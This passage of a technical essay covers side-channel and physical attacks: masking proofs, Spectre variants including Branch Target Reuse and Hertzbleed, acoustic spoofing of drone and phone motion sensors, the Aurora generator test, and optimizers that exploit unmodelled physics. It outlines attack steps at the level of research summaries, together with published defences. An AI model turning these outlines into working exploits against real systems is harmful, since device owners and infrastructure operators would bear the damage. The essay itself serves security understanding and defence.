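The two-share multiplication fails the glitch condition because one probe on c₁ now reveals a₁, b₁, b₂ and r, and b₁ and b₂ together give b. Spreading the calculation over two clock cycles fixes this. The circuit calculates r ⊕ a₁b₂ and stores it in a register, then adds a₁b₁ in the next cycle. A probe in the first cycle reveals r, a₁ and b₂. A probe in the second reveals a₁, b₁ and the stored bit, which looks random without r. Neither set reveals a or b. Faust and colleagues proved a version of this for any number of shares, and their experiments on a programmable chip supported it.

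They also derived a bound for careless designs in which all three effects occur together. Let f be the largest number of shares of one secret that enter any block. A circuit that resists 2f(c + 1)q ordinary probes also resists q extended probes. With f = 2 and c = 1, a circuit needs security against eight ordinary probes, and therefore nine shares, to resist one extended probe. The overhead of masking grows roughly with the square of the number of shares, so nine shares have about 20 times the overhead of two.

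Masked circuits need proofs because intuition about combining them is unreliable. According to *Glitch-Resistant Masking Revisited*, several later hardware schemes had no proof for arbitrary numbers of shares. Faust and colleagues report that researchers then found flaws in such schemes as the number of shares increased. Even circuits that resist glitches and are safe to combine in the ordinary probing model may not be safe to combine when glitches occur, so a proof has to cover glitches and combination together.

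The robust model still leaves out the amount of noise. A real power measurement gives a noisy sum over the whole chip rather than the exact values of a few wires, so an attacker can observe all the shares at once, but only imprecisely. *Masking Security Proofs* (2019) reports that the noisy leakage model, in which the observer gets a noisy function of every value, is often considered the closest to real devices. Proofs in that model are difficult, so most designers rely on the probing model instead.

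Masking makes the number of measurements needed for an attack grow exponentially with the number of shares, but only if there is enough noise. If the noise is ten times as large as the effect of one share, an attack takes on the order of 10² measurements against one share, 10⁴ against two and 10⁶ against three. If the noise is no larger than that effect, extra shares add little security. Extra shares also add operations for the attacker to measure, so the noise needed for security rises with the number of shares.

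Two further gaps are physical. Faust and colleagues acknowledge that the number of coupled wires, c, may be hard to determine, and that nobody had fully demonstrated whether attackers can exploit couplings. The model also covers only observation, so it excludes attackers who induce faults by changing the voltage.

### Constant-time software and Spectre

Software can leak secrets through its running time, which an attacker may be able to measure over a network. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a simple processor that takes one cycle to divide by 0 or 1 and 32 cycles to divide by any other number. The time taken to divide by a secret number therefore reveals whether the secret is 0 or 1.

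Memory accesses leak more. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, which takes a few cycles to access, while main memory may take hundreds. An attacker who shares the processor can time accesses to find out which addresses another program has used.

Cryptographers responded with constant-time programming, in which a program must not use a secret to choose a branch, a memory address, or an operand for an instruction whose timing varies. Tools such as ct-verif can check these rules by comparing two copies of a program that differ only in their secrets. The program passes if the branches, addresses and relevant operands are always the same in both copies.

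This analysis follows the program one instruction at a time, in the order the programmer wrote, but modern processors do not run it that way. When a branch depends on data that has not yet arrived from memory, the processor predicts the outcome and continues along the predicted path. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and takes the other path. Programmers can ignore this speculative execution because it never changes a program's output. In ordinary use, wrong predictions happen constantly and only slow the program down.

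In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit what remains after a wrong prediction. Reineke presents a simple version. A program checks that an input is smaller than the length of an array A, and if so reads y = A[input] and then B[y]. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker supplies valid inputs until the processor learns to predict that the check will succeed.
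2. The attacker supplies an input beyond the end of A. The processor speculatively reads a secret byte there as y, and then loads B[y] into the cache.
3. The processor discovers the error and discards y, but B[y] stays in the cache. The attacker finds out which part of B is now fast to access.

The cache stores data in blocks. If a block holds 32 one-byte entries of B, the five lowest bits of y determine only the position within a block, so the attacker learns the other three bits. If the program reads B[32y] instead, every value of y selects a different block, so the attacker learns all eight bits.

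The program never reads beyond the end of A in sequential execution, so a proof that it does not leak data stored there is correct if execution is sequential. But the attacker controlled which way the processor mispredicted and what it executed before detecting the error.

### Contracts between hardware and software

Processor manuals specify what each instruction computes but generally do not limit what it may leak. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, proposed contracts to fill this gap. A contract lists the information that each instruction may reveal, such as the address of a memory access. Running a program produces a contract trace, the sequence of everything the contract allows to leak. Security then follows from two conditions:

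- **Software:** if two runs differ only in their secrets, they have the same contract trace.
- **Hardware:** if two runs have the same contract trace and start with the processor's caches and predictors in the same state, an attacker observes the same thing in both.

If both conditions hold, changing only the secrets does not change what the attacker observes. Programmers can prove the first condition without knowing how the processor works inside, and hardware designers can prove the second without knowing which programs the processor will run.

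A contract for the processor with variable division times might allow every divisor to leak. The processor satisfies this contract, and a program that divides a secret by 7 is safe because the divisor is always 7. The processor would violate a contract that allowed only the dividend to leak, because dividing 0 by 0 and 0 by 42 would produce the same contract trace but take 1 and 32 cycles, respectively.

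To account for Spectre, the contract also covers the instructions the processor executes after a wrong prediction. The trace of the program with arrays A and B then includes the address of B[y], which depends on a secret, so the program fails the software condition. One repair is to force the index into the valid range with a bitwise operation before using it, so even the wrong path cannot read beyond A.

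Proving the hardware condition is much harder. Reineke reports that researchers have verified it for a few small open-source processors, including Ibex, DarkRISCV and Sodor. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) presents a method that has also worked for a simple out-of-order processor, which may execute instructions in a different order from the program's. Verification does not yet scale to commercial processors, and their manufacturers keep the designs secret.

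Intel and ARM promise that certain instructions take the same time regardless of their data, if software switches on a special mode. But Reineke notes that these promises do not rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and that nobody has yet expressed them as precise contracts. For commercial processors, researchers can only search for violations of a contract. They run a program with two sets of inputs that should be indistinguishable under the contract, and check whether the hardware behaves differently. These tests have found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

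### Hertzbleed

An attacker may learn something about a secret even if a program takes the same number of clock cycles for every secret, because the length of a cycle can change. Hertzbleed, an attack of this kind disclosed in June 2022, affects processors that lower their clock frequency when they reach a limit on power or heat.

A processor's switching power is proportional to fV², where f is its frequency and V is its voltage. If the processor lowers V in proportion to f, its switching power is proportional to f³. Suppose one secret makes a calculation draw 1% more power than another secret would at the same frequency. To stay within the same power limit, the processor has to run about 0.33% slower. A calculation of 3 billion cycles takes one second at 3 GHz, so the slowdown adds about 3.3 milliseconds, which an attacker can measure remotely by averaging over repeated requests.

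The researchers used this to recover keys from servers running constant-time implementations of SIKE, then a candidate for quantum-resistant encryption. They sent messages designed to make long stretches of the calculation operate on zeros if a guess about the key was right. Zeros cause less switching, so the processor drew less power, ran faster and replied sooner.

Before Hertzbleed, power analysis mostly required measuring equipment near the device. Hertzbleed turned differences in power into differences in time, which constant-time programming was supposed to eliminate. Intel and AMD planned no microcode fix, and Intel instead gave programmers guidance on protecting their code. Stopping the processor from changing its frequency also works but can make it much slower.

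Contracts of the kind Reineke defines do not cover Hertzbleed. His model lets the attacker see part of the processor's state in every cycle but does not include how long a cycle lasts. Two runs can therefore be identical cycle by cycle and still finish at different times. He does cite a proof that the Ibex core satisfies a power contract, which limits what its power consumption may reveal. To rule out Hertzbleed in the same way, a designer would need such a contract for a far more complex processor and a model of how that processor sets its frequency.

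### Branch Target Reuse

*Branch Target Reuse*, disclosed in September 2026 by VUSec at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describes a new variant of Spectre. Some branches jump to an address that the program calculates as it runs, and the processor predicts that address from a table of earlier destinations. The attack targets just-in-time compilers, which translate programs into machine code while they run and later reuse the memory that held the code. When new code replaces old code, the processor ensures that it eventually executes the new instructions, but it may keep the old prediction.

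The group demonstrated the attack on Linux, which lets ordinary users install small filter programs that the operating system compiles and runs:

1. The attacker installs and runs one filter, so the processor's table records the address where its code starts.
2. The attacker removes it and installs a second filter that occupies some of the same memory, placed so that the old starting address falls in the middle of the new code.
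3. When the branch runs again, the processor speculatively jumps to the old address. There it finds constants that the attacker chose when writing the second filter, and executes them as instructions.

These instructions read secret data and leave a trace in the cache. On recent Intel processors, the attack read arbitrary memory at 8 bytes a second despite all the enabled protections. That is slow, but the attacker can use the operating system's own lists to find the data they want in memory. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that obtaining the hash of the administrator's password took three to five minutes on Ubuntu 24.04 with default settings.

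Linux has an optional defence that scrambles the constants in filter programs so that an attacker cannot use them as instructions. VUSec bypassed it by hiding instructions in jump distances, which Linux does not scramble.

GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages, was the most instructive target. Its strictest mode forces every memory address into a permitted range, much like the repair for the arrays A and B. This works if the processor always forces the address into range before accessing memory. In the group's experiments, the processor speculatively jumped past that step and could read outside the range. GraalVM's activity happened to erase the predictions before an attacker could use them, but the group does not consider this a fundamental obstacle. The group also found the attack feasible in Firefox, though it did not build a complete exploit.

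GraalVM's code would satisfy a contract that covers only wrong guesses about whether to take a branch, because every such path includes the forcing operation. Adding speculative jumps to arbitrary addresses would extend the contract to the new attack, but almost no useful program could then satisfy the software condition. The practical repair is to prevent the jumps. Linux now clears the predictions on all processor cores when a filter reuses memory that held an earlier filter. Oracle has also deployed a fix. The processor manufacturers said that software should handle the problem with existing mechanisms.

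### Are the theorems converging?

Masking has made measurable progress. None of the attacks described here refuted a theorem, and the original probing model is a special case of the robust one, with no physical effects. In the robust model, glitches, transitions and couplings each let a probe reveal a few more values, which a designer can offset with more shares or an extra clock cycle. With enough noise, each added share multiplies the attacker's work, while the implementation's overhead grows only with the square of the number of shares.

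This works because the original theorem limited the amount of leakage, whatever its cause. A newly discovered effect that reveals two more wires per probe weakens a design by a known amount, and a design with enough extra shares stays secure. But the noise and the reach of couplings still have to be measured, as does the reach of Rowhammer.

The record for commercial processors is much worse. After Spectre, manufacturers added hardware to keep one program from influencing the predictions used for another or for the operating system. Researchers have since bypassed these protections in several different ways:

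- In 2025, Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, in *Branch Privilege Injection*, showed that processors update their predictions with a delay, so a prediction can end up with the wrong privilege level.
- VUSec's *Training Solo* defeated even perfect isolation between programs by making the victim's own code train the predictor.
- Semiconductor Engineering (2025) reported on VMScape, in which a virtual machine on an AMD processor read the memory of the software hosting it at 32 bytes a second.
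- In August 2026, The Hacker News (2026) described an attack that times a hardware interrupt to fall between the moment the processor cleans its predictor and the moment the operating system uses it. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, reports that it read the Linux password file in 18 minutes.

A count of attacks is imperfect evidence, because more researchers are now looking, with better tools. The newer attacks also need more elaborate preparation, and the August 2026 attack depends on a gap of a few nanoseconds. But an ordinary program can carry out that attack without special privileges, and Branch Target Reuse worked on a default installation, so such attacks are still feasible.

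Unlike masking, most of these protections came without a proof that the processor satisfies a contract. Each blocked a known route to the predictor, and the next attack used another. Processor designers also keep adding optimizations, and Reineke points out that a future one could create a new leak without violating any published guarantee. A proof about software running on such a processor may no longer apply when the owner buys a newer model.

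Work on small processors suggests that this is not inevitable. Researchers can now derive a contract automatically from the design of a simple core and prove that it captures every leak visible in their model, although people still have to propose the kinds of leak to consider. Reineke suggests that designers may have to build complex processors around a contract from the start, because verifying a finished design is too difficult, but he says no method for designing them this way exists yet.

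## Resonance: sensors, structures and generators that stop behaving as rigid bodies

Like leakage models, the models engineers use for solid parts can omit a physical effect, because they usually treat a part as rigid. Random jitter in the atoms averages out, so it does not make this model inaccurate, but a force that acts on the whole part can still bend it. How far it bends depends on how fast the force varies, and at certain frequencies a weak force can produce a large motion.

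### When a part counts as rigid

The simplest model of a part that can deform is a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with damping c, pushed by a force F(t):

m x″ + c x′ + k x = F(t),

where x is the displacement, x′ the velocity and x″ the acceleration. After a knock, the mass vibrates at its natural frequency, f₀ = √(k/m)/2π. The quality factor, Q = √(km)/c, measures how slowly the vibration dies away. It takes Q/π cycles for the amplitude to fall to about 37% of its starting value.

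A steady force F₀ moves the mass by F₀/k, the static deflection. If the force has the same peak size but oscillates at frequency f, the amplitude of the motion is

(F₀/k) / √((1 − r²)² + (r/Q)²), where r = f/f₀.

For Q = 10,000, this gives:

| Frequency of the force, as a share of f₀ | Motion, as a multiple of the static deflection |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.99 | 50 |
| 1 | 10,000 |
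| 2 | 0.33 |

A real solid has many natural frequencies, and near each of them it behaves much like this model. Engineers can treat it as rigid if its static deflection is negligible and its lowest natural frequency is far above the frequencies of the forces on it. A steel bar 10 cm long and 1 cm thick, free at both ends, has a lowest natural frequency of about 5 kHz. A machine that shakes it 50 times a second bends it about 0.01% more than an equal steady force would.

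### A tone and the same power in noise

At its natural frequency, a part moves Q times as far as under a steady force. Noise has much less effect, because it spreads its power over many frequencies. Suppose a noisy force has root-mean-square size F and spreads its power evenly over a bandwidth B that includes f₀. The root-mean-square displacement is then

(F/k) √(πQf₀/2B),

which grows only as the square root of Q. A tone of the same power at f₀ produces QF/k.

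Compared with a steady force of size F, noise covering 0 to 40 kHz moves the mass of a sensor with a natural frequency of 20 kHz and a Q of 10,000 89 times as far, and the tone moves it 10,000 times as far. The noise would need nearly 13,000 times as much power as it has now to match the tone.

The square root arises because random pushes mostly cancel, as in the case of the wire with a hundred neighbours. When Q is high, vibration dies away slowly, so the motion at any moment is the sum of pushes from roughly the last Q/π cycles, about 3,200 in this example.

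A tone has this effect only if its frequency is close to f₀. The response stays above 70% of its peak only within a band f₀/Q wide, here 2 Hz. A frequency picked at random between 0 and 40 kHz would land in that band once in 20,000 tries. The tone must also last a good fraction of a second for the motion to build up, and everyday sounds seldom meet both conditions.

### Sound against drone gyroscopes

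Drones and phones measure rotation with a MEMS (microelectromechanical systems) gyroscope, a chip containing a tiny mass that vibrates continuously. When the chip turns, the mass also moves sideways, and the chip converts that movement into a reading. Sound at the resonant frequency can move the mass sideways without any rotation. Manufacturers usually place this frequency above 20 kHz, beyond human hearing, to keep it away from everyday noise.

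In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues tested 15 gyroscope models from four manufacturers. They put each one 10 cm from an ordinary loudspeaker in a soundproofed chamber and played single tones up to 30 kHz, in steps of 100 Hz. Seven models resonated, three of them at or below about 20 kHz. The spread of their readings rose by a factor of up to 31, although the chips were not moving.

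The eight negative results are weak evidence of safety. For five of those models, the datasheet gives resonant frequencies that the team did not find, even with steps of 50 Hz. Son and colleagues suggest that the steps may have been too wide. A resonance 2 Hz wide, as in the example above, would usually fall between two test tones.

The team then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and fixed a small speaker above each sensor. The first drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software used the gyroscope's readings without checking them, so the motor commands swung between their minimum and maximum. About 30% of the speaker's maximum amplitude was enough. When the sound stopped, the drone could climb normally again.

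The second drone kept flying normally. Its gyroscope resonated only on the axis that measures changes in heading, and the drone also had a magnetometer, which measures heading independently.

### How sampling turns vibration into a steady reading

Making a drone's sensor readings fluctuate can crash it, but steering a device requires false readings of a chosen value. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues produced such readings in accelerometers, which measure acceleration from the displacement of a mass on a spring. An amplifier enlarges the signal, a low-pass filter is supposed to remove fast vibrations, and a converter samples the result at regular intervals.

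One attack works when the filter lets some of the vibration through. Suppose the converter takes 150 samples a second and the attacker plays a tone at 3,300 Hz. The tone completes exactly 22 cycles between samples, so every sample catches the wave at the same point. If the vibration has amplitude A, the reading is

true acceleration + A cos φ,

where φ is the phase of the tone at the moment of sampling. The added term is constant, so the vibration looks like steady acceleration. At 3,280 Hz, it would instead look like a slow oscillation of 20 cycles a second. By varying the tone's amplitude or phase, the attacker can shape the false reading over time.

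The other attack exploits the amplifier. If a vibration is too strong for the amplifier's range, the amplifier cuts off the peaks of the wave. If it cuts off more on one side than the other, the average is no longer zero. The filter removes the vibration but keeps the average, which again looks like steady acceleration.

Trippel and colleagues tested two samples each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, with tones from 2 to 30 kHz at about 110 decibels. Fifteen models gave the fluctuating readings required for the sampling attack, and 13 gave the constant shift that comes from the amplifier. Three showed neither effect. The researchers made several sensors output a signal that spelled "WALNUT".

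The sampling attack was hard to sustain because an attacker cannot control the sensor's clock. It lasted only a second or two on digital sensors, whose sampling times were irregular, but could last tens of seconds on analogue sensors with an accurate converter. The amplifier attack does not depend on the timing of samples, so it can continue indefinitely. In one such attack, a music file played on a phone steered a toy car by causing false readings in the phone's own accelerometer.

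### Defences and later attacks

A sensor can defeat the sampling attack by sampling at random moments. Trippel and colleagues add a random delay of up to one resonance cycle before each sample, so the samples fall at random points on the wave and averaging them removes most of the vibration. With a vibration of amplitude 1 g (g being the acceleration due to gravity), the average of 100 such samples is typically off by 0.07 g. The defender supplies the randomness, as in Richard Lipton's codes. Another method takes two samples half a cycle apart, where the vibration has opposite signs, and averages them to cancel it.

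Neither method stops the amplifier attack, because the clipped wave has a false average before sampling. Preventing the clipping requires an amplifier with a wider range or an extra filter in front of it. Designers could also raise the natural frequency, f₀, with a stiffer spring. But the mass's displacement under a given acceleration is proportional to 1/f₀², so doubling the natural frequency cuts the displacement the sensor measures to a quarter.

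Shielding reduces the sound that reaches the sensor. In tests by Son and colleagues, barriers of paper, acrylic, aluminium or foam cut the sound's effect on one gyroscope to 24%, 16% and 60% of its unshielded size on the three axes. The effect is roughly proportional to the sound's amplitude, so an attacker could offset the largest of these reductions with about six times the amplitude.

Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Un-Rocking Drones*, say that shielding, circuit changes and sampling changes all require new hardware, and propose recovering the true readings instead. Trippel's team had offered its sampling methods as software updates, but only for devices whose software controls the converter.

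Combining several sensors also helps, as the magnetometer did on the second drone. A survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles (a different *SoK* from the one on fault attacks) finds that combining sensors reduces the effect of acoustic attacks on deployed systems.

Controlling a sensor inside a finished product is harder than controlling one on a test bench. In *Injected and Delivered* (2018), Tu, Lin and colleagues noted that earlier attacks had ignored drift in the sampling rate and that few had worked well on real systems. *Siren Song* (2025) has since reported successful attacks on accelerometers in extended-reality headsets, which use motion sensors to track the wearer's head.

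*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) attacks drones that film and follow a moving person or vehicle. A motorised mount called a gimbal steadies the camera by turning it against any rotation that its gyroscope measures. Sound makes the gyroscope register rotation that did not happen, so the gimbal turns the camera away. The drone's tracking software relies on objects moving smoothly from one frame to the next, so the sudden shift can make it follow a different object.

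The attack uses feedback to compensate for clock drift. When the camera starts to turn the wrong way, the attacker shifts the tone by half a cycle, which reverses the false rotation. In simulations with two commercial gimbals and five trackers, the drone switched targets in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in another 18.6%. In bench and flight tests on a commercial drone, the attack succeeded 95.5% of the time.

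These figures depend on conditions that favour the attacker. The attacker must first study an identical gimbal. In the main version of the attack, they also need brief access to the drone to attach a sound source and a motion sensor, and nobody else can be near the two targets.

### The Aurora generator test

Large machines can fail through bad timing as well as through resonance. A generator connected to the grid turns in step with all the others because magnetic forces lock them together. If it is disconnected, it drifts out of step, and reconnecting it then forces its heavy rotor back into step, which violently twists the shaft.

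In March 2007, Idaho National Laboratory used this effect to wreck a 27-ton diesel generator for the US Department of Homeland Security. The test, called Aurora, simulated an attacker who controlled the equipment connecting the generator to the grid and repeatedly reconnected the two out of step.

Protective relays are supposed to disconnect a machine when conditions become dangerous. *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability* (Zeller, 2011) explains why ordinary relays did not prevent the damage. Grids constantly produce small, brief disturbances, and a relay that reacted to each one would keep disconnecting healthy generators. Engineers therefore make relays average their measurements and wait briefly before acting. This works if brief disturbances are harmless, but those used in the test damaged the generator.

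Torque on the shaft reached up to five times its normal level. After more than a dozen jolts, smoke filled the room. Control Global's *18 years later* (2025) reports that the test damaged 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and destroyed the coupling between engine and generator. The laboratory sold the engine for scrap. Instruments on the surrounding grid recorded no noticeable effect.

Accounts differ on how much protection the attack overcame. Zeller, who worked for a relay manufacturer, writes that the simulated attack switched off the check that the two sides of a connection are in step before it closes, and that the generator also lacked vibration and overspeed protection. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* denied in 2013 that the test had disabled any such check. If Zeller is right, the test is weaker evidence that such an attack would damage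 a fully protected machine. But he also writes that standard generator protection would not stop a well-executed attack, partly because the check may cover only the generator's own connection and not others further away.

His remedy is to require the check at every point where two parts of the grid can join, including manual switches. An article in Power Magazine recommended a separate device costing less than a few thousand dollars, and reported that only two utilities were installing them. Its co-author Joe Weiss, an engineer who has long campaigned on the issue, argues in Control Global that the gap remains. He also describes damage to cooling motors at a US data centre after the local utility's relays reconnected them, but nobody kept the records needed to tell whether this was an attack or an accident.

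### Bridges that set the timing of their own loads

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened, in a steady wind of about 68 km/h. In 1991 Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan pointed out that the frequencies do not fit the long-standing textbook explanation, which was resonance with whirls of air that the wind shed from the deck. The whirls would have formed about once a second, but the deck twisted once every five seconds.

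Instead, the twisting deck changed the airflow around it, and the altered airflow pushed the deck further in the direction it was already moving. Engineers call this flutter. In a simplified model, with x as the angle of twist and m, c and k as the corresponding rotational quantities, the wind subtracts from the damping:

m x″ + (c − w) x′ + k x = 0,

where w grows with the wind speed. Once w exceeds c, any small twist grows from cycle to cycle. The wind does not need a rhythm of its own, because the bridge's motion sets the timing of the force.

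London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, swayed sideways when crowds crossed it on its opening day, 10 June 2000. The operators closed it two days later. Each walker pushes the deck slightly left, then right. If 1,600 people walk out of step, their sideways forces typically add up to only about 40 times one person's. But people on a swaying deck adjust their steps to keep their balance, and on average this pushes the deck in the direction it is moving.

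If each walker contributes a force equal to a times the deck's velocity, N walkers reduce the damping from c to c − Na, and the swaying grows when N exceeds c/a. In tests on one span of the bridge, the motion stayed small until about 160 people were walking and then grew rapidly. Igor Belykh and colleagues argued in 2021 that the swaying can grow this way even if the walkers don't fall into step with one another. Engineers added dampers, which raised c, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

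Before the repair, the bridge was not even passively robust, since a crowd on opening day is part of a footbridge's usual environment. The error was to treat the load as independent of the bridge's motion. An engineer who assumed this could do the arithmetic correctly and still greatly underestimate the risk.

### The song that crashed laptops

In August 2022 Raymond Chen, a programmer at Microsoft, described a problem that a colleague recalled from the Windows XP era. A computer manufacturer had found that playing the music video of Janet Jackson's "Rhythm Nation" crashed some of its laptops, as well as a nearby laptop that was not playing it. The song contained a resonant frequency of the laptops' hard disks. A disk's read head has to follow a track less than a micrometre wide, so a small vibration can make it miss.

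The story is second-hand and includes no measurements, but the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2022-38392. The entry describes an attack by someone near the computer, although Chen's account involves no attacker.

According to Chen, the manufacturer added an audio filter to the laptop to remove the frequencies that disrupted the disk. The filter protects the disk from the laptop's own speakers, but not from the same song played on another device in the room.

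### Correlation and intent

A force adds energy to a vibrating part at a rate equal to the force times the part's velocity. A force unrelated to the velocity removes energy about as often as it adds it, but when the force stays in phase with the velocity, energy builds up until damping or breakage limits it. This holds whether an attacker tunes the force, a song happens to contain the resonant frequency, or the structure's own motion sets the timing.

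An attacker can find a weakness that would rarely be hit by chance. In the example with a resonance 2 Hz wide, someone with an identical sensor could try all 20,000 bands, at half a second each, in under three hours. The result would probably carry over to the target, since the two samples of each accelerometer model that Trippel and colleagues tested behaved identically. An attacker can also adjust the force when conditions change, as in Banshee. Flutter needs no search or adjustment, because the structure's own motion changes the force on it.

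Intent matters most when the damage requires several unlikely conditions together. Engineers already knew that a single out-of-step reconnection could harm a generator, but more than a dozen in quick succession, with the protection failing to intervene each time, would be very unlikely to happen by accident. According to Waltman's *Aurora*, the three-minute test took almost a year to plan. Perry Pederson, who led the project, wrote in Langner's *aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014) that the hack was fairly trivial for someone with the right training and access. Discovering the weakness had taken a team of engineers a lot of work.

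## Optimizers that exploit physics or models without hostile intent

An attacker who wants to find a sensor's resonant frequency can try thousands of tones and keep the one that works. Engineers run the same kind of search whenever they ask a computer to find a good design. An optimizer is any process that searches many options for one that scores well. If designs score higher where an abstraction fails, the optimizer tends to select those designs, even though nobody intends harm.

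### A circuit evolved on a real chip

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) let a search program design a circuit directly on a chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections software can set. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 V for one and 0 V for the other.

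The task is easy with a clock or an external timing component, but Thompson provided neither. A signal crosses each cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones have periods of a millisecond and a tenth of a millisecond. The search worked as follows:

1. Generate 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the chip, play five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and score the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.
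3. Keep the best string, and make 49 new ones by recombining high-scoring strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Each test took five seconds, so the 250,000 tests in 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Designers of digital logic restrict feedback loops so that every gate has time to settle. Thompson's score did not enforce this rule, and the final circuit had many unclocked loops, so it was not a digital circuit in the usual sense. Some of its ancestors produced outputs that wavered faster than the chip could switch between logic levels.

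To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether performance suffered. Only 32 of the 100 cells made a difference. Several of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. One was essential even though its output led nowhere. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, which the chip's logical description leaves out.

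Later analysis did not establish how the circuit measured time. Stray capacitance was the most likely explanation, but neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

The circuit worked perfectly over the temperature range of about 10 °C that the chip was exposed to during the search. The output flickered for one tone at 43.0 °C and for the other at 23.5 °C. Ordinary logic chips work over a far wider range.

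When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, so it had come to depend on small differences between cells that the digital abstraction treats as identical. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new location, and only 100 more generations were needed to restore perfect performance.

As a fix, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and rewarding only circuits that worked on all of them. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) reports that he later developed this idea into a test environment called the Evolvatron.

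Newer chips also differ from one another. Whitley and colleagues loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four FPGAs of one modern model and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. Clocked logic tolerates such differences, but they may break a circuit that relies on exact delays.

### An oscillator that was really a radio

A later experiment at Sussex produced a circuit that depended on equipment outside it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a board on which software could connect ten transistors through programmable switches. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator that needed no capacitors. Random transistor networks almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded a large output signal, even if it was only noise. He gave no credit for frequency at or below 60 Hz, so that circuits could not earn it by picking up 50 Hz mains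 hum.

Ten of 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other high-scoring circuits amplified radio signals from nearby PCs instead of oscillating stably, with copper tracks on the circuit board serving as the aerial. Each test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

These circuits would have had no signal to amplify without the PCs. The genuine oscillators were sensitive to their parts and surroundings too. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some circuits stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading them made them work again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the software set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them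 as a path to ground, and failed without it.

A score can also leave out part of what the designer wants. Whitley and colleagues tried to evolve an oscillator by counting how many times its output rose past 2 V in one second. The best circuit produced the right count with irregularly spaced pulses, and in later measurements its frequency was off by up to 100 Hz.

### Why search selects errors

Simple statistics explain why a search finds such effects when accidents rarely do. Suppose each design's score is its true quality plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A design picked at random has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of an error above 4. But among 250,000 designs of equal true quality, the one with the highest score has an error of about 4.6 on average.

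If true quality varies as much as the error does, the highest score is about 6.5 above the average. Half of that is error, but the winning design is still much better than a typical one.

This calculation assumes the optimizer picks from a fixed list. Thompson's search also built on its earlier successes, so it could reach configurations that a random sample of 250,000 would almost certainly have missed.

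### Checkerboards in structural design

Most engineering optimization uses a model instead of real hardware, so the errors it exploits are errors in the model. Topology optimization, for example, searches for the stiffest shape for a part of a given weight. The software divides the available space into small elements, usually squares in two dimensions, and selects which ones to fill with material. It estimates stiffness with the finite element method, which calculates how far the corners of each square move and interpolates between them.

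Topology optimization results often contain areas where solid and empty squares alternate like a checkerboard. The solid squares touch only at their corners. A real part would have almost no stiffness there, because all the force would have to pass through single points. Sigmund and Petersson's 1998 survey, *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, reviews why these patterns appear and how to prevent them.

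This happens because simple four-cornered elements greatly overestimate the stiffness of a checkerboard. When a large checkerboard is stretched uniformly, the two solid squares that meet diagonally at each corner pull on it with equal and opposite forces. In the model, the corners therefore stay where the uniform stretch put them, and each solid square resists as much as it would inside a solid block. Since half the squares are solid, the modeled checkerboard is half as stiff as solid material in every direction.

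No real structure that is half solid and half empty can do better than that. Parallel strips reach this limit along their length but have almost no stiffness perpendicular to it. An optimizer set up to find stiffness in several directions therefore gets an excellent score from a pattern that would fall apart.

The same elements work well for parts that people draw, whose walls usually span many elements. Smaller squares do not remove the problem if the optimizer can still fill each one separately, because the calculation above applies to squares of any size. An engineer can expose the error by dividing each square of the finished design into many elements, which lets the material near the corners deform realistically.

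One repair uses elements with extra points along their edges. Another is a filter that averages each element with its neighbours, which blurs an alternating pattern into a uniform grey. Commercial software now includes such filters. SIMULIA's *Settings of the Mesh Filter*, a manual page for one such program, warns that a structure with checkerboard areas "is not a valid design". The filter also addresses a related problem, in which a finer grid leads to a completely different structure.

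### Airfoils tuned to their test conditions

An optimizer can also produce misleading results when the physics in the model is adequate but the score covers too few conditions. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) tried to reduce the drag of a wing section he had designed for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft, at a lift coefficient of 1.25. The lift coefficient measures lift relative to air speed and wing area, and it was expected to range from 1.0 to 1.5 in flight.

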